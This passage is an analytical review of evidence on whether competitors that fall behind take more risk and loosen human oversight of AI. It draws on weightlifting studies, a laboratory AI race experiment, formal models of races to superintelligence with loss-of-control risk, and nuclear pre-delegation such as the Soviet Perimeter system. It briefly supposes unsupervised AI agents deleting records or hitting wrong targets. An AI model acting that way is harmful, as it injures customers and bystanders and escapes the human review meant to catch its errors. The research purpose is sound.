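These ideas are hard to test on companies because a failed gamble and bad work look the same from outside. Weightlifting avoids this problem because athletes must announce each weight before they try it, which creates a public record of the risk they intended, separate from the result. Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two lifts. A heavier weight earns a better score if the athlete lifts it, but the attempt is more likely to fail.

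*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses data on 41,550 weightlifting attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Many attempts fail, so rankings change a lot during a competition. The success rate falls from 73% on the first snatch to 40% on the third, and from 81% to 32% in the clean and jerk. The typical athlete's best and worst interim ranks are 6.4 places apart, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same athlete at different ranks within one competition.

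Athletes announced the lightest weights, relative to what one would otherwise expect of them, when they were in first place. The announced weights rose steadily from first place to sixth and then fell, and from about seventeenth place onward they were no higher than in first. This pattern fits the simple theory's prediction that contestants who trail within reach of the prizes take the most risk.

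The smaller details also fit this explanation. The two largest jumps in risk between neighbouring ranks are from first to second and from third to fourth. The athlete in first place can't rise, and the one in fourth is just outside the medals. Athletes also announced 1.2 kg more when the rival ahead was close and the rival behind was far back, and 1.2 kg less when the reverse was true. The hump remained after Genakos and Pagliero controlled for these distances.

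The size of the effect is less certain than its shape. Athletes in sixth place attempt between 0.65 and 0.89 kg more than those in first, depending on which differences between athletes and competitions the analysis controls for. When the analysis also accounts for how earlier attempts affect rank, the estimate rises to 1.8 kg or more, about half of the usual increase from one attempt to the next. But an extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by only about 1.2 percentage points. Even on the larger estimate, then, professionals with a lot at stake accept only roughly 2 percentage points more risk of failure when they are sixth instead of first.

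Genakos and Pagliero also found that leaders lift worse. At a given weight, an athlete is at least 10% more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first, a difference they attribute to psychological pressure. Counting only failed lifts would therefore overstate how much risk the leaders chose to take. Accident counts are a similarly poor measure of which AI company took the biggest risk.

In *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, Nishihata and Otani (2024) studied bench press competitions, with 175,983 lifters in the largest of three equipment categories. Lifters attempted heavier weights when a higher-ranked rival was within reach, but also when a lower-ranked rival threatened to overtake them. Trying to overtake someone made failure more likely, especially on the last attempt, while pressure from below slightly improved the chance of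 success. In simulated competitions without this pressure, lifters generally chose lighter weights.

These are mostly amateur events without prize money, so the stakes differ from those at the Olympics. Still, they show contestants who are ahead taking more risk because someone is chasing them, contrary to the simple rule that leaders play safe. A leading AI company that loosens its controls when a rival gets close would be behaving similarly.

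### An AI race in the laboratory

The most direct experiment on AI competition, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), also has the title closest to the substitution claim. It analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of the 471 people recruited online. Each participant played a company in a "technological race" against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

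The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more than Safe in each round, whatever the opponent did. But choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything, while losers faced no setback.

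Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect 61 each in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Participants in the two riskier groups still chose Unsafe about 56% of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected participants to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but there was no detectable difference. They also expected participants' attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between coin-flip gambles, to predict how often participants chose Unsafe, but it didn't. The 10% group, which they added after the first results came in, chose Unsafe more often, at 64%.

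The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses that the researchers designed after these predictions had failed. In the main regressions, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. In the simpler versions, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 or 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move. But in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the player's own last move was the best predictor, and the effect of the opponent's last move fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent response to the opponent may therefore reflect similarity between two people who played the same game.

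The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. The full regressions let the effect of race position depend on what both players had just done. Adding up the coefficients gives the effect of being one step further ahead on the log-odds of choosing Unsafe. A negative number means that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead:

| Previous round | Not controlling for the player's first-round choice | Controlling for it |
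|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.25 | +0.21 |

The title rests largely on the effect in the top row, which is statistically significant in one full regression (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the effect is reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. The difference between players who had just chosen Safe and those who had just chosen Unsafe is better established (p = 0.016 and 0.011) than the effect in the title. In the regressions that estimate a single effect of position for all situations, the coefficient is slightly positive and not significant at the usual level.

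These averages may hide a real effect of falling behind. A player's lead in this game is exactly half the difference between the numbers of Unsafe choices the two players have made, so people who like to play Unsafe get ahead and keep playing it. This makes leaders look bold even if falling behind pushes people towards risk. Controlling for the first-round choice moves the estimates in the direction this explanation implies. But the rule also means that players in the experiment fell behind because they had been more careful than their opponents, not because they had weaker technology. Starting some players a few steps back at random would separate the effect of position from the effect of temperament.

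The rules also give a losing player a reason to choose Unsafe that is unrelated to catching up. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose collects the extra 1.4 units per round at no risk. A player far behind should therefore choose Unsafe every round, whereas in Liu's model that player would quit. Unsafe is also not a high-variance move in the sense of contest theory, because it always produces 1.5 steps. The experiment tests whether people will accept a later risk in exchange for guaranteed speed.

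Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which strategies spread when they earn more, and it reproduces the broad differences between the risk groups. It has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. They treat the copying strategies as rough stand-ins for a response to race position, but the model can't confirm that people respond to position, because none of its strategies depends directly on who is ahead.

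The title "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is therefore too strong. The paper lists the exploratory analysis among its limitations and cautions against reading the results as causal. The data provide somewhat better evidence that people become less careful when their opponent does. If that holds outside the laboratory, rivalry would lead everyone to loosen controls, as Arbel and Tokson expect, but those behind would not necessarily loosen them more than those ahead.

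Choosing Unsafe is also a poor stand-in for granting autonomy. The instructions never mentioned AI, and no participant handed a decision to a machine or chose how closely to supervise one. A participant might have pictured an Unsafe company as one that skipped tests, ignored regulations or overworked its engineers, and any such company could still make a product that asks for permission at every step. Players who took the risk also bore the whole setback themselves, while a company that drops human review can often leave customers or bystanders with part of the damage. An experiment on the substitution claim would give participants systems with different error rates, let them pay for human checks, and see whether those who were behind bought fewer.

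## Formal models of AI races and what they predict for the laggard

In formal models of AI races, one side's gamble could cause a disaster that ruins everyone, whereas a competitor that gambles in an ordinary contest risks only its own result. Each side must therefore weigh how much it wants to win against how much it fears a catastrophe. Depending on the model's assumptions, the laggard takes the fewest precautions of anyone, waits until it has caught up, or never stops racing.

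### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, and several later models build on it. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

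A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, or how bad the team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it minds a rival's victory as much as a disaster.

Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team that lowers its safety slightly has a better chance of overtaking a rival, but it also makes a disaster more likely in all the cases where it would have won anyway. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, these effects balance when a team with capability *x* chooses

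*s*(*x*) = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1)

where *n* is the number of teams and *s* can't exceed 1. More capable teams are more careful, because they are more likely to win and so have more to lose from a disaster.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 1, the formula sets each team's safety at half its capability, so the leader chooses 0.4 and the laggard 0.3. Their scores are also 0.4 and 0.3, so the laggard takes fewer precautions and still loses. The same happens with any pair of capabilities, because a team's score always rises with its capability. The chance of disaster in this example is 60%, and it depends only on the leader's choice of safety.

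Now suppose both teams know how capable each of them is. The leader can then calculate how careful it can be without making it worthwhile for the laggard to overtake it. This level is the capability gap divided by enmity, which is 0.2 here. The leader's score is then 0.6. The laggard could match that only by abandoning all precautions, and disaster would be certain if it won that way. Because the laggard is close behind, the leader now runs an 80% risk of disaster instead of 60%.

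Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also derive the laggard's choice when standings are public. It is the leader's safety multiplied by 1 − *e*. The two teams' choices at two levels of enmity are as follows:

| | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, standings private | 0.40 | 0.30 | 60% |
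| Enmity 1, standings public | 0.20 | 0 | 80% |
| Enmity 0.5, standings private | 0.53 | 0.40 | 47% |
| Enmity 0.5, standings public | 0.40 | 0.20 | 60% |

When standings are public, a team with a given capability chooses less safety if it is behind than if it is ahead. At an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety of 0.2 when it trails a team at 0.8, but 0.4 when it leads a team at 0.4. This matches the substitution claim if low safety means high autonomy. When standings are private, a team can't respond to its rank because it doesn't know what its rank is.

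However, both teams take more precautions as the gap widens, although the laggard still takes fewer than the leader. At an enmity of 0.5, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and the laggard's to 0.4.

The model also leaves out the main reason for the complement claim, which is that a team can relax its precautions when its system makes fewer mistakes. The chance of disaster depends only on *s*, so a capable team that takes no precautions is as dangerous as an incompetent team that takes none. In terms of the earlier equation, *A* = *a* + *bR* + *cG*, the model includes the effect of being behind (*cG*) but not the effect of reliability (*bR*).

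### Deploying a technology before understanding it

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race in which the risk depends on how well each side understands its technology. Two states compete to be first to deploy a technology that gives a decisive advantage, such as a new AI weapon. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and at the end of each period a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

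In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. A state at level 2 can deploy the powerful level-2 version or the weaker level-1 version, which it understands better. A state at level 1 can deploy only the level-1 version. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology, so its deployments never fail or cause disasters.

Below level 3, an attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or fail, in which case the race goes on. More powerful versions fail less often. The risk of disaster is lower when a state deploys a version one level below the most powerful it can build. A level-1 weapon is therefore more dangerous when a laggard at level 1 deploys it than when a leader at level 2 does. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*, where *e* is again enmity and lies between 0 and 1.

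To see how the laggard decides, suppose that an attempt with the level-1 version ends the race 14% of the time. The laggard has an 11% chance of disaster and a 3% chance of victory, while the leader has a 1% chance of disaster and a 13% chance of victory. Suppose also that learning is so slow that neither side expects to reach the next level before the race ends.

If the laggard waits while the leader keeps trying, the leader eventually wins in 13 cases out of 14 and causes a disaster in the other, so the laggard's average loss is 0.93*e* + 0.07. If the laggard's own attempt ends the race, it causes a disaster in 11 cases out of 14, and the average loss is 0.79. The laggard should therefore make an attempt only if enmity (*e*) is above about 0.77. At that level, it prefers an attempt that is nearly four times as likely to end in disaster as in victory, because it regards the leader's victory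 as almost as bad as a disaster.

If the laggard catches up to level 2, it can deploy the level-1 version with only a 1% risk of disaster. Two tied states that both wait each have an even chance of losing, which costs *e*/2 on average. A deployment that ends the race costs 1/14 on average, so the tied states start deploying once enmity exceeds about 0.14. This produces three regimes:

| Enmity | What the laggard does | What the leader does | Chance of disaster with one side behind | Chance of disaster if tied |
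|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Waits | Waits | 0 | 0 |
| 0.14 to 0.77 | Waits | Waits or deploys the weaker version | Up to 7% | 7% |
| Above 0.77 | Deploys | Deploys the weaker version | 43% | 7% |

Under Proposition 2 in the paper, deployment depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the weaker technology ends the race, whether by victory or disaster. If this product is at most twice the risk of disaster from holding back a level, nobody deploys until the technology is safe. Between that threshold and a second, higher one, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, because the laggard waits until it catches up. Above the second threshold, the laggard deploys at once, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

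A laggard is therefore dangerous only when it is both hostile and capable enough to have a real chance of winning. A hostile laggard with useless technology waits, and so does a capable one that doesn't much mind losing. This resembles the weightlifting results, in which athletes took the most risk when they were behind but still within reach of the prizes. A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful, since the leader may deploy a riskier version to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

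The proof of Proposition 2 requires a low risk from holding back, an intermediate risk from not holding back, and learning that is either slow enough or fast enough. Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations over a wider range of values. When the model has several equilibria, they study the one with the lowest risk of disaster, so their results describe rivals who manage to settle on that equilibrium.

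Most competition between AI companies probably involves too little enmity for the laggard to gamble. A company that loses a market can usually survive, copy the winner or sell something else, and its managers would surely prefer this to a catastrophe that kills them. Hostile states in a crisis could more plausibly reach the necessary level of enmity.

### How safer technology can increase the risk

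People who feel protected by a safer technology sometimes take more risks with it. This is called risk compensation, and it can cancel out some or all of the gain in safety. Stafford and colleagues show that in a race it can even leave everyone in more danger than before.

In one example, two states have a modest enmity of 0.3 and one is a level behind. Their choices depend on the risk of disaster from deploying the most powerful version a state can build. When this risk is above about 20%, both states wait, and if they become tied, they deploy only the weaker version. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits but the leader deploys the weaker version, and if they become tied, both deploy the stronger one. Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have.

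Solving the model with the values in this example shows how much these changes matter:

| Risk per deployment of the most powerful version | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|
| 22% | 4% |
| 18% | 9% |
| 16% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% |

Cutting the risk per deployment from 22% to 16% would roughly quadruple the chance of disaster. Even at 5%, the lowest value the example permits, the race would be slightly more dangerous than when the technology was so bad that nobody used it.

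Greater enmity makes this perverse effect less likely. Bitter rivals deploy their most powerful technology even when it is quite dangerous, so an improvement in safety changes their behaviour less and usually reduces the risk. Moderate rivals, by contrast, can be tempted into deploying it by a small improvement. The model has only three knowledge levels, which exaggerates the sudden jumps at 17% and 20%, but the opposing effects behind them don't depend on having exactly three.

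The same thing can happen when a firm decides whether to keep human review, even without a rival. In the earlier review example, with a loss of 4 per error, a firm should keep review if its system succeeds 85% of the time and drop it at 86%. That one-point improvement would raise uncaught errors from zero to about 0.8 an hour. The firm gains, but other people may be worse off if they bear part of the loss.

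Risk compensation is a form of the complement claim, since actors give better systems more freedom. It applies to both leaders and laggards, though the leader will usually be the first to have a system reliable enough to make more autonomy tempting. So a laggard that stops requiring human approvals just after its model improves a lot may be responding to the improvement rather than to being behind.

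### What rivals know about each other

AI companies and states often have a poor idea of how far ahead or behind they are. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. In one case they modeled, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, so talent can matter more than skipping precautions. If neither team knows its own capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the average chance of disaster is 33%. If each also knows the other's, it is 42%.

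When capabilities are public, two teams that are almost level abandon most of their precautions, but a leader that is far ahead can be more careful. In the example with a leader at 0.8 and an enmity of 1, publishing capabilities makes the leader more careful only if the laggard's capability is below 0.4. The average effect therefore depends on how often the rivals are close. When enmity is lower and talent matters little, public information can be safer.

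Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, with the chance that state *i* beats state *j* equal to

exp(*mk*ᵢ) / [exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)]

where *k* is capability minus safety and *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10, and almost always if *m* is 100. The model by Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

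More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety brings a larger increase in the chance of winning. Decisiveness (*m*) also determines whether secrecy makes a race safer. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9, public standings are safer when *m* is below about 6 and private standings are safer above it. When *m* is low, luck plays a large part, and a close race no longer forces both sides to abandon their precautions. The larger effect of public standings is then to let distant rivals relax.

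When states keep their capabilities secret, a state with weak technology takes few precautions because it fears that it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States responded by rapidly building more of its own. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

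The missile race shows that a state's belief that it is behind can change its behaviour, even when the belief is false. It is weaker evidence about safety or oversight, because a state can build a thousand missiles and still keep strict control over each one. It also creates a problem for testing the substitution claim with public rankings, because a company would act on where it believes it stands, which may not match its actual position.

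States may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may fear one less than democracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. A laggard could be the more reckless side for this reason alone, and the leader could take fewer precautions in response.

### Whether a distant laggard gives up

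Stafford and colleagues predict that a laggard with little chance of winning will wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite result. In its model, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically important work) or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be ruinous for both.

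Suppose that the loser gets nothing, technological uncertainty is low, and the laggard would have a 12% chance of winning if both states paused. If only the laggard races, its chance rises to 38%. It will therefore pause alongside the leader only if losing control is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. States further behind are harder to persuade to pause, because this threshold rises from 1.6 for a state level with its rival and approaches 4.2 for one hopelessly far behind.

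In this example, when losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses even though the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The leader is likely to win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake a cautious rival. Of all the race models, this one most closely matches the picture of a responsible leader and a reckless laggard.

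The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, only the winner can, so a state that will almost certainly lose is very unlikely to cause one and risks almost nothing by racing. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, any state that deploys its technology can cause one, so a distant laggard that races takes on a large risk of disaster for a small chance of winning.

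The assumption that any actor can cause harm is more realistic for autonomy. An unsupervised agent can delete a customer's records or attack the wrong target whether or not its maker comes to lead the industry. A distant laggard that grants more autonomy therefore suffers from the resulting mistakes at once, unless it can shift the harm onto others. This means the prediction by Stafford and colleagues that distant laggards hold back should count for more here, although their model covers only one large disaster and not repeated ordinary errors.

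Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, go further than Roussel and colleagues in treating the laggard as harmless. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more capable system gets too far ahead of safety research. In the equilibrium where the firms restrain themselves, the laggard always develops at full speed, while the leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up.

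In this model, the follower develops faster than the leader but is not more reckless, because it repeats steps the leader has already taken and adds no risk until it reaches the frontier. A laggard that releases models twice as often as the leader could therefore be repeating work that others have already done.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to maintain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that starts racing can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This makes racing more tempting for both firms, whereas in the one-off model by Armstrong and colleagues, ignorance could keep everyone careful. The results differ because restraint over time depends on each firm being able to see and respond to what the other does.

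### How much of the risk comes from rivalry itself

A laggard may be taking risks that all competitors take. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can perform a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level). In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe on reaching the goal rises.

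If there are enough firms, every firm races even though it expects the technology to do it more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win. That reasoning applies to any firm with some chance of winning, whatever its rank.

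The effect of giving each firm more resources also changes at this point. More resources always speed up development. According to UChicago Harris, they can also make it safer when there are few competitors, because firms can afford to spend more on both. This suggests another way a poor firm could end up with weak safety: it may lack the money for both and be unable to give up speed. But the published results concern the number of firms and their resources, not their rank, so applying them to a poor laggard among rich rivals is a guess.

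Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much the prize for winning matters. In the model, three equally capable labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if a common rule limited how much of their computing power they used for research. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the labs race and about 4% under the common rule.

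Removing the competition for the prize would close more than 90% of that difference. It would close less if the labs were first made to count all the harm they might cause one another, and averaging over the two orders in which these changes could be made attributes 65% of the difference to competition. These figures depend heavily on assumptions, because Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario and sets the strength of competition so that the labs race at the assumed speed. Still, in this model a race can become very dangerous even when no lab is behind.

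### When low safety means less oversight

None of these race models has a variable for autonomy. Their actors choose precautions, a version of a weapon, a speed of research, or whether to pause. Some of the models in the section on human review, such as Caro-Burnett's, include autonomy but not a rival actor. The substitution claim involves both, so applying a race model to it requires assuming that low safety means less human oversight.

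*Safety Not Guaranteed* comes closest to justifying that assumption. Its versions of a technology can differ in operating procedure as well as design, and keeping a person in command is a choice of procedure. Stafford and colleagues mention President Eisenhower's decision to let commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him first, and armies' reluctance to remove humans from the control of robotic weapons. In both cases, a human check takes time that could decide a battle, and removing it makes an accidental war more likely.

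Low safety can fairly be read as less oversight when removing the person both improves the actor's chance of winning and makes a serious accident more likely. Letting a drone attack without permission may meet both conditions when the enemy jams its radio link, since the drone couldn't otherwise attack but may hit the wrong target.

The first condition often fails for weak systems in ordinary work. In the earlier review example, with a loss of 4 per error, the laggard earned nothing once it dropped review. Yet Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one unit, however bad its technology.

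Relaxing that assumption changes the result a great deal. In the earlier example, the teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, an enmity of 1 and public standings. With complete safety, the laggard's score is −0.4, and removing all precautions raises it by 1, to 0.6. If removing all human oversight raised it by only 0.5, because the unsupervised system made so many mistakes, the laggard could reach a score of at most 0.1. A laggard that depends on its human reviewers would therefore put much less pressure on the leader, which could win with a safety of 0.7 instead of 0.2. The chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 30%.

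The second condition fails if the machine makes fewer errors than its human supervisor. Some experts expect automated weapons to become less prone to error than soldiers. If that happens, removing the human would make an accident less likely. Granting autonomy would then make the actor both faster and safer, so it would have reason to do so even without a race.

Low safety also has little to do with oversight when it refers to how an AI system is built. In Gan's model, labs spend a fixed share of their computing power on safety, and the danger comes from the speed of their research. Roussel and colleagues define complete safety as a pause in development. Neither the share spent on safety nor a pause in development determines how closely people supervise the systems already in use.

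*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) addresses oversight more directly by modeling a race in which AI capability outgrows people's ability to verify what AI does. Each country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and work on making AI follow human intentions slows capability growth. Both countries therefore cut that work to the lowest level they can tolerate. But if leader and laggard end up at the same minimum, the race weakens oversight in both countries and leaves the laggard's no weaker than the leader's.

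The models also differ from most uses of AI agents in who is harmed by a failure. In the models, a disaster usually harms both competitors, and this restrains a laggard with moderate enmity. Stafford and colleagues get similar results in an extension where the damage falls mainly on the state that caused it. Neither version describes a company whose agent harms customers or strangers while the company pays for only part of the damage. Such a company could drop human approvals at a level of enmity where the laggard in these models would still hold back.

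## Nuclear delegation by states that fear losing command

Since the 1950s, nuclear-armed states have had to decide how much human control to give up to keep their weapons usable under attack. In the race models, a state cuts precautions to win. A nuclear state may cut them because it fears that a first strike would kill its leaders, or isolate them from their forces, before they could order a reply. Nuclear history is only indirect evidence about AI, because a state can have this fear whether its technology is good or bad, and most of the states that acted on it delegated to officers rather than machines.

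### The always/never dilemma

A state wants its nuclear weapons to fire whenever its leaders give the order and never to fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem. Locks, codes and rules that require two people to act together help to prevent an unordered launch, but they can also block an ordered one if the codes don't get through. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, distinguishes forces that "fail safe", because they can't launch after losing contact with their leaders, from forces that "fail deadly", because they still can. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.)

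Pre-delegation means authorising subordinates or machines in advance to use force, in case command is cut off. An attacker then can't escape retaliation by killing the leadership, but an accidental or unauthorised launch becomes more likely.

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates when this is worthwhile. Suppose that without pre-delegation a state has a chance *s* of still being able to order retaliation after a first strike, and that pre-delegation makes retaliation certain. Suppose also that certain retaliation lowers the chance of an enemy attack by *k*, compared with no retaliation, and that a partial chance of retaliation has a proportional effect. If an accidental nuclear war is as bad as an enemy attack, the state should pre-delegate when the added risk of accident, *a*, is small enough that

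*a* < (1 − *s*)*k*

Suppose *k* is 10 percentage points. A state whose command has a 95% chance of surviving should accept at most 0.5 percentage points of added accident risk, while a state whose command has a 40% chance should accept up to 6. This is the nuclear version of the substitution claim. But a state with fragile communications may also have crude locks and poorly trained crews. If pre-delegation raises accident risk by 8 percentage points for the fragile state and 0.1 for the secure one, only the secure state should pre-delegate, as the complement claim predicts.

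The value of *k* also changes over time. It is close to zero when nobody is about to attack, and it rises in a crisis. Narang argues that every nuclear state hands over the ability to launch at some point, and that states differ mainly in when they do it:

| When crews gain the ability to launch | States | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| In peacetime | United States in the Cold War; British submarines | Confidence in safeguards and crews |
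| Early in a crisis | Probably Pakistan and North Korea | Doubt that command would survive an attack |
| In the middle of a war, if at all | South Africa; Israel for most of the Cold War | The weapons were mainly a way to draw in outside help |
| Very late | China | Fear of unauthorised use, and confidence that command would survive |

These placements are partly guesswork, because states keep their command systems secret. They also concern whether a crew is able to fire without permission, which is different from whether it is authorized to.

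In peacetime, a state might delegate the authority to launch nuclear weapons because its safeguards are excellent or because its command might not survive a first strike. Narang thinks that probably no state now delegates for fear of losing its command, though Pakistan may have done so briefly after its nuclear tests in 1998.

### Eisenhower's advance instructions

In late 1959, President Eisenhower approved instructions that gave top commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies (National Security Archive, *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, 1998). NATO expected the Soviet-led armies to outmatch it on the ground in Europe. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how Eisenhower's doctrine relied on nuclear weapons to offset those larger forces. According to Narang,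 Washington believed it had to pre-delegate authority over its short-range weapons to deter an attack even if command failed. Those weapons had few physical controls until the 1960s, when the United States fitted them with permissive action links, coded locks built into the warhead.

The instructions limited how commanders could use nuclear weapons. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, summarises a February 1957 draft that restricted commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president at once. According to the National Security Archive, later releases show that presidents accepted almost automatic use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances, partly to make an all-out nuclear exchange less likely.

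The powers of the American commander in Europe are less clear, because the government has kept most of those instructions secret. One released passage, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, concerns a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States, but it doesn't settle whether the commander could have used nuclear weapons first against an advancing army.

The American case fits the substitution claim if being behind means having fewer troops, but the United States led in nuclear command. Narang argues that it was willing to delegate partly because it trusted its procedures and personnel, and he finds that no other nuclear power seems to have delegated as much. Submarine crews could launch after losing contact with Washington, and for much of the early Cold War the crews of bombers on airborne alert could physically deliver their bombs. The severity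 of the threat and the quality of the safeguards both favoured delegation, so the American case can't be used to separate their effects.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union went further and let a machine decide when its leaders had lost command. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, would have ensured retaliation after a successful American first strike. Accounts vary, but Horowitz and colleagues describe the basic sequence:

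1. In a crisis, Soviet leaders activate the system.
2. Sensors check for the light, radiation, shock waves and pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has contact with the military General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, the system transfers launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
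5. The officers launch rockets that fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in their silos.

In this version, the machine puts a junior person in charge, and that person still makes the final decision. Former Soviet officials disagree about how much of the system existed. Some said the Soviet Union studied and perhaps developed it but never put it into service. Others confirmed it was active but were vague about how automatic it was. *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that declassified interviews raise the possibility of a fully automatic system. Horowitz and colleagues note that the denials might refer only to such a version, which would reconcile some of the accounts.

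Moscow also kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if its purpose was to deter Washington. Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on such systems, called the secrecy "utter stupidity", according to an article in West Hawaii Today (2012). Horowitz and colleagues report that Perimeter was instead meant to calm the Soviet leaders themselves. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. Delegating the last step could therefore give leaders more time to think.

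That time could be valuable, because warning systems make mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles with the highest confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50 and reported a malfunction, which turned out to be correct. Perimeter's duty officers would have had a harder task, because they would have lost contact with the people best able to tell them what was happening.

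Soviet leaders feared that their country would soon fall behind in nuclear weapons, although it was not clearly behind yet. From the late 1970s they worried increasingly that the United States was seeking decisive superiority. They used a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of forces and indicate when a pre-emptive strike would be necessary. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched the leaders' suspicions, so the program's results reinforced the fears that had led the leaders to rely on it. The United States had also acted on a fear of losing ground in the 1950s, when it believed in a missile gap that did not exist.

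### Pakistan's short-range missiles

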